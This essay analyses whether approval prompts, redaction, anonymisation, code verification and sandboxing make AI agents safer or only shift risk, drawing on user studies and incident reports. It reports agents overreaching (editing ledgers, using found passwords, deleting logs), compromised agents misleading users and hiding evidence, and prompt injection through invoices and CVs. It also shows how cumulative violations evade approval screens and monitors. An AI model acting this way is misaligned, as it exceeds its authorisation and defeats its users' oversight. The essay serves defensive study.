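# Do human approval, redaction, anonymisation, code verification and sandboxing make AI agents safer, or do they move the risk elsewhere?

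## How an agent acts, where the five safeguards sit, and what counts as reducing risk

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It can read files, run programs, search the web or send email, and it decides for itself which to do next. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with its tools. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers a person can ignore, an agent changes things outside itself, so a bad decision may delete a folder or send an email.

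People who use agents put safeguards around them. Five of the main ones are:

- Human approval: the software pauses before an action and asks a person to allow or deny it.
- Redaction: software removes or masks chosen items, such as names or passwords, before passing data on.
- Anonymisation: someone changes the data so that nobody can identify the people in it any longer.
- Code verification: tests, review or mathematical proof check a program against its specification, which is the statement of what the program must do.
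- Sandboxed execution: the agent's code runs in an isolated environment (a sandbox) that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach.

Each safeguard can stop some kinds of harm, but it can also shift harm onto a tool it doesn't cover or a person nobody consulted. The firm that installed it may then look safer even though total harm has not fallen.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

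1. The agent software combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the software carry out one action, such as running a command.
3. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and replies again. This goes on until it answers without a tool call.

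Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and three fail. It reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. In bigger jobs, the agent makes dozens of tool calls in sequence.

The model only writes requests, which ordinary software carries out. Before the software acts, a rule or a person can allow, block or alter the request. Blocking a request does not end the task, because the model receives the rejection as a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

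Instructions in the prompt constrain an agent less reliably than rules in the software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that prompts and training shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. Long tasks can weaken instructions further, because when the prompt nears its maximum length, the software replaces older material with a summary that may omit a specific instruction from the start of the job.

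Tool results also go into the same prompt as the user's words. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the model still receives all of it as text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, describes agents as unavoidably conflating instructions and data. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, aiming to divert the agent from its user's purpose.

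### An invoice task and three sources of harm

Suppose a finance clerk asks an agent to reconcile last quarter's supplier invoices with the firm's bank payments and to email only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent lists the files in the invoice folder and opens them. It writes a short script that matches invoices to payments and adds up the amounts. It then runs the script, reads the output and sends the email. In doing this, it handles supplier names, contact details and bank account numbers, none of which the auditor has asked for.

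Anthropic sorts the dangers by where they start: with the user, with the model, or with an outside attacker.

The clerk may carelessly give the agent the whole finance drive, including payroll, because that is quicker than picking out a folder. Or the clerk may dishonestly ask the agent to leave out one supplier. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a dishonest insider who asks an agent that installs security patches to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

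The model can do harm that nobody asked for. It may make a mistake, such as counting a credit note as an invoice. It may also overreach by taking an action beyond the task, such as editing the ledger to make mismatched figures agree. It isn't clear that better models solve this problem. Anthropic thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions.

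An outside attacker might send the firm an invoice that tells the agent to forward the account numbers, in text a person would overlook. Attackers can also target the agent's tools. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on can then modify contracts and approve payments.

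NIST's categories are slightly different. They separate adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from misbehaviour by an uncompromised model, and they have no category for the user. The user matters here because a safeguard that works well against one source of risk may be useless against another. A filter that looks for departures from the clerk's wishes will catch the agent editing the ledger against those wishes, but it will miss the edit if the clerk wanted it or if an attacker talked the clerk into pasting in the instruction.

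### Where each safeguard acts on the invoices

Redaction comes first. Before the agent opens the invoices, software replaces account numbers and contact names with placeholders, so the agent never receives them and cannot leak them. Because the script still needs amounts, dates and a way to tell suppliers apart, the firm has to decide which items to mask. Software can also redact the outgoing email.

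Anonymisation has the wider aim of preventing re-identification, which means working out who someone is from supposedly anonymous data. Some suppliers will be sole traders, and a plumber whose name has been removed from an invoice may still be recognisable from the date, the amount and the address of the job. On this task, anonymisation matters mostly if the firm keeps or shares the invoice data, for example to test the next version of the agent.

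Code verification comes between writing the script and running it. The specification might require that no payment match more than one invoice, and that each supplier's total equal its invoices minus its credit notes. Tests run the script on sample invoices, and a reviewer reads it. A proof, where someone can produce one, covers every input the specification allows. None of these checks covers the email.

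The sandbox restricts the script while it runs. The script gets a copy of the invoice folder, one place to write its output, and no network connection, so a faulty script can spoil the output but can't reach the ledger. Because the sandbox has no network connection, a separate tool has to send the email. The firm can limit that tool with an allowlist, a list of destinations permitted without further approval, which here would contain the auditor's address.

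Approval fits best just before the email goes. The clerk sees a prompt showing the recipient, the message and any attachment, and allows or denies the email. The firm could also require approval before the script runs, or before every step. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval where an error would be serious or hard to reverse, and wants system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when it is needed.

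### Counting the harm

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Anthropic uses the same two components for agents: how likely a failure is, and how much damage it could do. To compare safeguards one also needs to know how often the agent acts and how much gets stopped. Expected harm is then

H = Σₖ nₖ × pₖ × (1 − dₖ) × Lₖ

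where each k is a path by which an action can lead to a loss. On that path, n is the number of actions, p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, d is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the safeguards stop) and L is the average loss when one gets through. The sum runs over every path and everyone affected, including suppliers who have never heard of the agent.

The safeguards affect different variables. Approval raises d for actions that trigger a prompt, and verification raises it for faults in the script. Redaction and anonymisation mostly lower L, because a leaked file does less damage once the account numbers are removed. A sandbox can do both by blocking some actions and limiting the damage the others can do. Training is the main way to lower p, the chance that the model proposes something harmful.

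To illustrate the sum with invented figures, suppose the firm runs the task 1,000 times. In 1% of runs, the email would expose supplier data, at an average loss of £500. In 2%, the totals are wrong, at a loss of £400 each time, but the clerk usually checks the totals and catches half of these errors. The firm now adds an approval prompt that catches 80% of the bad emails.

| Case | Exposed data | Wrong totals | H |
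|---|---|---|---|
| No approval prompt | £5,000 | £4,000 | £9,000 |
| Prompt added, clerk checks totals as before | £1,000 | £4,000 | £5,000 |
| Prompt added, clerk catches only a quarter of wrong totals | £1,000 | £6,000 | £7,000 |
| Prompt added, clerk stops checking totals | £1,000 | £8,000 | £9,000 |

Anyone who measured only exposed data would report the same 80% improvement in all three cases with the prompt.

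The comparison has to hold useful work constant. Switching the agent off reduces its own H to zero, but someone still has to reconcile the invoices, and a tired clerk makes mistakes too. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, a 1998 article on the side effects of protective measures, makes a similar correction for workers who clean up toxic waste. It counts only the difference between the risk of that job and the risk of the job they would otherwise have had. "Comparable work" here means the same invoices reconciled to the same standard, however many actions that takes. If blocked calls lead the agent to make more attempts, n rises and the increase counts. A wrongly blocked email also counts as one more path, with the cost of a late audit as its L.

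One weakness of the formula is that a supplier's lost privacy and a firm's lost money aren't measured in the same unit. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of work on environmental regulation, Esty reports long-standing complaints that such calculations undervalue whatever is hard to price and hide who bears the loss. He still prefers open analysis to tradeoffs that nobody examines. When losses can't be converted to a common unit, it is better to list them side by side and say who bears each.

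### Reducing risk and moving it

A safeguard reduces risk if H falls for comparable useful work. It moves risk if one term falls but another rises, offsetting some or all of the gain. If the offset is partial, as with the clerk who still catches a quarter of the wrong totals, the safeguard reduces risk by less than it appears to.

The distinction predates AI agents. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple (1985) argued that a safety rule can lower a risk or merely shift it to another technology or person, and that the rule should be judged by its net effect. He counts seat belts as a clear benefit even though they occasionally do harm. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener later classified such cases in their book *Risk vs. Risk*. As Esty summarises them, a "risk offset" reduces the gain against the original danger, and a "risk substitution" replaces the old danger with a new one. A "risk transfer" moves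 the same kind of harm to different people, and a "risk transformation" changes both the harm and the people affected.

For agents it helps to track four directions:

- To another component. The sandbox keeps the script off the network, so the firm stops worrying about leaks and leaves the email tool unrestricted. The gap is a real one in Codex, whose sandbox, Bolin notes, applies only to the command-running tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.
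- To another person. The firm redacts its own bank details and leaves the suppliers' in the file, and a fraudster who can't use the former uses the latter. Whipple's example is a rule that owners reinforce old masonry, which protects passers-by from falling bricks and may kill workers who fall from the scaffolding.
- To a later time. The script passes its tests on this quarter's invoices, the clerk reuses it unread, and next quarter a supplier changes its invoice layout. Flood dams did something like this on a large scale. In a study that Whipple cites, they stopped most floods and encouraged people to settle on the flood plain, where the rare flood that got through did more damage than floods had done before.
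- To another kind of harm. Redaction gives two suppliers the same placeholder, and what would have been a privacy breach becomes a wrong total.

Moving a risk isn't always a mistake, because the harm may fall on someone who knows about it, has agreed to it and is paid for it. Whipple uses these conditions to distinguish a worker's risk from a bystander's. But moving a risk is still a trade-off, which Wiener distinguishes from an improvement using the example of airbags that saved adults and killed some children. Weakening the airbag spares children but protects adults less, whereas a "smart" airbag that protects both better is an improvement. In the invoice example, an improvement might be an email tool that can send a table of totals but can't attach files.

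### What the evidence can and can't show

A controlled comparison gives the same tasks to people or agents with and without the safeguard, usually with harmful actions planted among them so that the experimenter knows the right answers. It is the best way to measure d and to show that the safeguard caused the difference. It can't detect a rise in risk on a path that nobody measured, and a short trial will miss harm that appears months later. The experimenter also chooses how often danger comes up, so the trial doesn't give the real p. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that many current evaluations of agent security only partly capture real deployment, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

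Usage data come from real work and directly give n and how often people allow, deny or interrupt. They rarely show which allowed actions were harmful, because good and bad approvals look the same in the records. People who choose to switch a safeguard on may also differ from those who don't, in skill or in the work they hand over, and a simple comparison of the two groups can't separate that difference from the safeguard's effect.

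Incident reports show that a path exists and what harm it did at least once, and they reveal paths that no experimenter thought to include. They can't give a rate, because they don't count the similar runs that went fine or the attempts that a safeguard stopped. They also miss harm that nobody noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that audit logs look legitimate when an attacker acts through a trusted agent. Anthropic says the same of data theft through a poisoned tool result, where the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A year without reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that d is high.

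Ideally, a controlled comparison would test whether a safeguard reduces risk or moves it, by counting losses on several paths at once, including losses to outsiders, and running long enough for late losses to appear. Wiener found equivalent evidence hard to get for regulation, because the data were thin and the world without the rules was difficult to model. A practical substitute is to combine an experiment that shows losses falling on the path the safeguard targets with usage data and incident reports, which can then be used to check whether losses rose on neighbouring paths.

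## How often people stop a harmful action when asked to approve it

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first came out, approval was its main protection. The agent could read files freely, but Anthropic required a person's permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. A request goes through these steps:

1. The model asks for a tool call, such as a command that deletes a folder.
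2. The agent software checks the call against its rules. If a rule already allows that kind of call, the software runs it without asking anyone.
3. If no rule covers the call, the software pauses and shows an approval prompt. In Claude Code this is by default the raw text of the command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of deployed agents.
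4. The person allows the call once, allows all calls of that kind from then on, or denies it.
5. The software runs the call or reports the denial to the model.

To stop a harmful call, the person has to read the prompt, work out what the command would do, realise it is harmful or outside the task, and then press deny. The catch rate is the chance that all four steps succeed. Someone who succeeds at each step 80% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, stops only 41% of harmful calls.

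### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how often people stop a harmful action when asked to approve it, and published the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

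Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The vendor then gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a model allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%, including all but six of those the testers stopped. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

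With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The doubts are about the set-up.

Anthropic has a stake in the result. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, and a low human score makes that decision look better. It calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to spot or whether they suited the automated reviewer. Simon Willison, a programmer outside Anthropic who has long worried about agent security, found the human result easy to believe. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he accepts that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% through, and he wants independent confirmation of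 Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A tester who reasoned that a vendor's test environment held nothing worth protecting was correct, but the experiment counted that tester's approval as a miss. People guarding their own work might do better. Other features of the set-up made testers more likely to stop the commands. They knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were blatant. Real overreach is often subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as looking like reasonable problem-solving that goes past what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find.

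The decline from 17% to 5% over a session may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

So 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate for any particular user. But the true rate could approach the 80% assumed in the invoice example only if the setting made a very large difference. In that example, the prompt cut the expected loss from exposed data from £5,000 to £1,000. At 13.6%, it would cut the loss to £4,320, a saving of £680. That saving would disappear if the prompt made the clerk slightly less careful about the totals, catching 41% of the wrong ones instead of half.

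### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data seem consistent with this. It first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks this is a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfectly attentive person would approve those. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that people refuse anyway, perhaps because the agent is going about the job the wrong way. The approval rate is then

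A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

The overall approval rate can't show whether people stop harmful commands. Suppose one approval prompt in 200 is for a harmful command, and people refuse 2.5% of the harmless ones. The approval rate would be 97.0% if they caught every harmful command and 97.5% if they caught none.

An approval rate above 90% is compatible with close scrutiny. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and an automated reviewer. The reviewer never gets tired, yet Cursor reports that it blocks only around 4% of the actions it checks and so allows about 96%. The comparison is rough because Claude Code users see different actions, since Cursor's allowlists and sandbox have already dealt with many routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have stopped reading or newer models may propose fewer things worth refusing.

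Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read some of what they're asked to approve. But people can reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions either.

Surveys come closer to showing what people do with approval prompts, but they rely on people's own accounts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, a share the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten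 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve each of seven kinds of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. About 64% gave that answer for at least one kind. It is easy to read too much into this last figure, because it includes anyone who often approves web access without close review, even if they check every deletion closely.

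More worryingly, they found that among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups probably explains it, since awareness is unlikely to make people careless. But the result counts against the idea that telling users about incidents will make them review actions closely. Developers of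 safety-critical systems, where mistakes can injure people, also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

Approval can't stop a harmful action if the agent never asks for it, however attentive the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without prompts. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in such a mode.

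### When an attacker controls the agent

People can at least see a dangerous command when it appears in a prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which an attacker has compromised the agent and the agent then misleads its user.

Researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and built nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, booking a trip and answering email. Each person did three tasks, and every task contained an attack. The recruitment agent, for example, favoured one applicant because of text hidden in a CV. The email agent sent private details to an outsider and then deleted the evidence. After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and they counted "unsure" as noticing.

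Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, which is close to what many products offer, 8.6% perceived the attack. This is the paper's best-known result. Across all participants, including those who got stronger warnings, the figure was 14.1%. The paper also gives a stricter figure of 2.7%, which counts only people who noticed something and correctly described how the attack worked. Roughly two in three of those who sensed a problem couldn't explain the attack correctly.

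The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three warnings. The table shows how many noticed something with each.

| Warning | Everyone | IT and coding experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper isn't consistent about its numbers. It describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables have groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also counts 85 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The 28% would be consistent with the lower percentages if it is the share of participants who noticed at least one of their three attacks and the lower percentages are per task. By any of these counts, participants missed most of the attacks.

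Li and colleagues emphasise the experts' results, which they call a paradox. In one coding task, where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts with the basic disclaimer noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of other users. The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and trust how it works. This is plausible, but the overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. A safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help. That still matters, because Anthropic justified approval in Claude Code on the grounds that its users are developers who can read a command and judge the risk.

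The stronger warnings helped, but unevenly. Only 24% of people noticed the opening disclaimer. The interrupting alert raised detection from 6.3% to 40% when the agent was writing cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% in web research, where a person can quickly check the result. In trip planning and email, where checking takes real work, detection reached only 15%. Overall, three in four people still noticed nothing, even though the researchers knew where the attacks were and could time the alert to them, an advantage a real product wouldn't have.

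People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected. If they carry that trust into later tasks, some of the risk moves to those tasks.

None of these participants had to allow or deny an action, so the study measures whether people notice trouble, not whether they would stop it. It complements Anthropic's experiment in this respect. The researchers also work at universities and have no commercial interest in an automated reviewer.

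### Habituation and automation bias

Older research on habituation helps to explain these results. People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After 50 harmless approval prompts, a user has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and pressing "allow" gets the work moving again. Habituation and tiredness together produce approval fatigue, which Anthropic saw within weeks of releasing Claude Code.

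People often approved requests without paying attention to them long before AI agents existed. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, apparently because years of compulsory licence screens had taught them to click. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 phone users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app asked for during installation, and 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

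Warnings can work, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. People ignored about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and 25% of Chrome's, but they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. The same people can heed one kind of warning and ignore another, so the 13.6% figure is not a fixed feature of human behaviour.

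Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring, because people are more likely to agree with a system that gives its answer before they have formed their own. An approval prompt also shows the user the agent's choice before they decide whether to object. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more industrial machines do, the less practised and informed their operators become, even though the operators still have to step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents.

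Habituation needs repetition, whereas automation bias can operate from the first prompt. Anthropic's experiment fits both. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 prompts. The rise is consistent with habituation, but most of the failure came before much fatigue could have built up. Automation bias may account for some of the early misses. Testers may also have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, misread the command, or not cared about a test environment, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Showing people fewer prompts should help, but under these conditions it would only return the catch rate to about 17%.

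People can fail to catch an agent's mistakes even when they make an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants tested an agent's code and looked over its results, but didn't gather the evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The way supervision was organised affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one they had seen.

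Designers have responded by changing what the approval prompt shows, as in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), and by letting users set standing rules, as in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

### When people do refuse, and what a refusal is worth

People refuse most readily when a request is of a kind they already consider dangerous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. For requests to delete something, 23.4% said they would never approve them and 69.2% said they were less likely to approve them. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve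 a request that didn't fit the task.

These are statements of intent, and the 1,053 testers show that behaviour can fall far short of them. But there is some evidence of real refusals. A fifth of the laboratory group in the Android study could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Some of the 52 real cases of overreach that Anthropic used to test auto mode came from employees' denials, so at least some people working on their own projects were stopping actions that deserved to be stopped.

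Inspecting diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers with this habit gave unreviewed approval less often for four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. People can also intervene outside the approval prompt. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can limit the damage from a long series of bad steps, but it comes too late for a single command that deletes a database.

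The strongest argument for approval is that even a low catch rate can be worthwhile when the potential loss is large. If an action has a 1% chance of being harmful and the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a prompt reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × 0.136 × L, where L is the loss if the harmful action goes through. If the worst outcome is £50 of work to restore a file from backup, the prompt saves about 7p on average. If it is an irreversible £50,000 loss, the prompt saves £68. Reading the prompt for ten seconds costs 10p for someone paid £36 an hour, so the prompt is worth showing only in the second case.

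Irreversible actions seem to be rare. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls made through its developer interface, or eight in every 1,000, as irreversible. One example is an email to a customer. Asking the user about all 1,000 calls takes nearly three hours and, with the same invented losses, saves about £225 if the user is tired and catches 5%. Asking about only the eight irreversible calls takes little more than a minute and saves £680 if the user catches 17%, as testers did early in their sessions.

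So fewer prompts could prevent more harm, even with an inattentive user. Anthropic's advice fits this. The company concedes that moving from careful manual approval to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

The calculation doesn't account for who bears the losses. L includes losses to everyone, but the person approving the action may bear none of them. If the finance clerk approves a bad email, the suppliers lose their privacy, whereas reading every prompt takes up the clerk's own time that same afternoon. Approving the email can also shift the blame to the clerk. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to do it well. A firm that adds a prompt its staff can't realistically evaluate may reduce its own exposure to blame more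 than it reduces the chance of harm to the suppliers.

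## What the approver is shown, and when the question is asked

An attentive clerk can still approve a harmful email if the prompt leaves out the fact that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes how this could happen in a task almost identical to the invoice example, where the auditor is to receive "summary totals only":

1. The agent reads the invoices, as the user intended.
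2. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right in the approval prompt, which covers only the final step. The email breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the attachment a step earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative authorisation failure. They contrast it with a local violation, such as an email to a forbidden address, which a person can recognise from the request. An allowlist wouldn't stop the cumulative failure either, because the auditor's address is on it.

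### Four versions of one approval screen

In November 2026 the same researchers published a test of whether a better screen would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working on email, documents or purchasing, and half the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, organised around the consequence of the action. It showed the user's restriction, quoted, at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. The reader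 could open the log entries behind that statement, but still had to decide whether the email violated the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

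Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, the researchers estimate that the fourth screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the rearrangement may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. It saved people a few seconds. But it made no difference in the cases where people most need help, which are violations that depend on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen, though that is a small sample.

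The better screens also make people slower and more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Suppose that 1% of requests are unsafe, rather than half, and that the study's rates still apply. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the fourth screen would stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend an extra 4.7 hours deciding. That could be a good trade for large payments, but it would be a bad one for routine file edits. The benefit would probably also shrink as people got used to the screens.

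The fourth screen relies on a monitor, which is software that records what the agent does and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The monitor can also act as a gate, blocking an action without asking anyone. In a test of two agents, each using a different small open model and facing 120 attacks, the gate cut the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With the gate on, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

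This suggests that if software can detect that an action breaks the user's rule, it should block the action rather than ask a person to approve it. The gate needs good records, though. When the researchers hid part of the record from the monitor, it caught only 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%, and the gate blocked so much harmless but untraceable work that agents completed just 77% of legitimate tasks. The gate also needs the user's actual restriction, such as "summary totals only". Without it, the monitor caught 37.5%.

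A monitor's mistakes may also mislead the approver. Someone who reads a confident but wrong statement about an attachment may be worse off than someone who reads no statement and opens the file. The researchers acknowledge this danger and haven't yet tested whether people would notice a false summary. They suggest sending people only the cases the monitor can't resolve, and marking which evidence is missing.

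### Commands that hide their effects

Even a local violation can be hard to see in the raw text of a coding agent's command. Among the 290 reports of file damage and related flaws in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. In one, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex responded with a dense one-line script and an offer not to ask again about the editing command in it. Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's set-up script authorises whatever the script contains.

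A wrong answer can do lasting harm. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. These cases come from public reports, which people are more likely to write after a disaster, so the proportion among all mistakes is probably lower.

The researchers' file system, YoloFS, asks for approval after a command has run but before its changes become permanent. It keeps the changes in a holding area and lists the files the agent altered, deleted or renamed, so the user can commit the changes or discard them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent used the same information to notice and undo the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine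 tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

For file changes, this seems clearly better than asking someone to predict what a script will do. It can't undo a leak, however, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. The final review is also an approval prompt, and the reviewer has to notice the one bad deletion in a list of wanted changes.

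### Rules written in advance

Another option is to ask before the agent starts, when the user has time to think. The user might set a rule, for example, that the agent may never spend money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) compared such standing rules with action-by-action approval among 113 US residents from outside the software industry.

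Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

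People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% for people who wrote rules. The adjusted gap is 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Overreach actions then came up as ordinary prompts, and participants approved two thirds of them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

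It's odd that these people approved so much, because the other group saw the same descriptions and approved only 40%. The 20-point gap counts automatic blocks too, so it can't be explained by the people most opposed to an action choosing "never" and leaving the more willing ones to answer the prompts. The extra participants who joined the rules group after random assignment had ended can't explain it either, since the gap was 25 points without them. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already done some of the checking, which would resemble Li and colleagues' finding that people trusted an agent more after a warning. This is only a guess, because the rules study didn't ask participants for their reasons.

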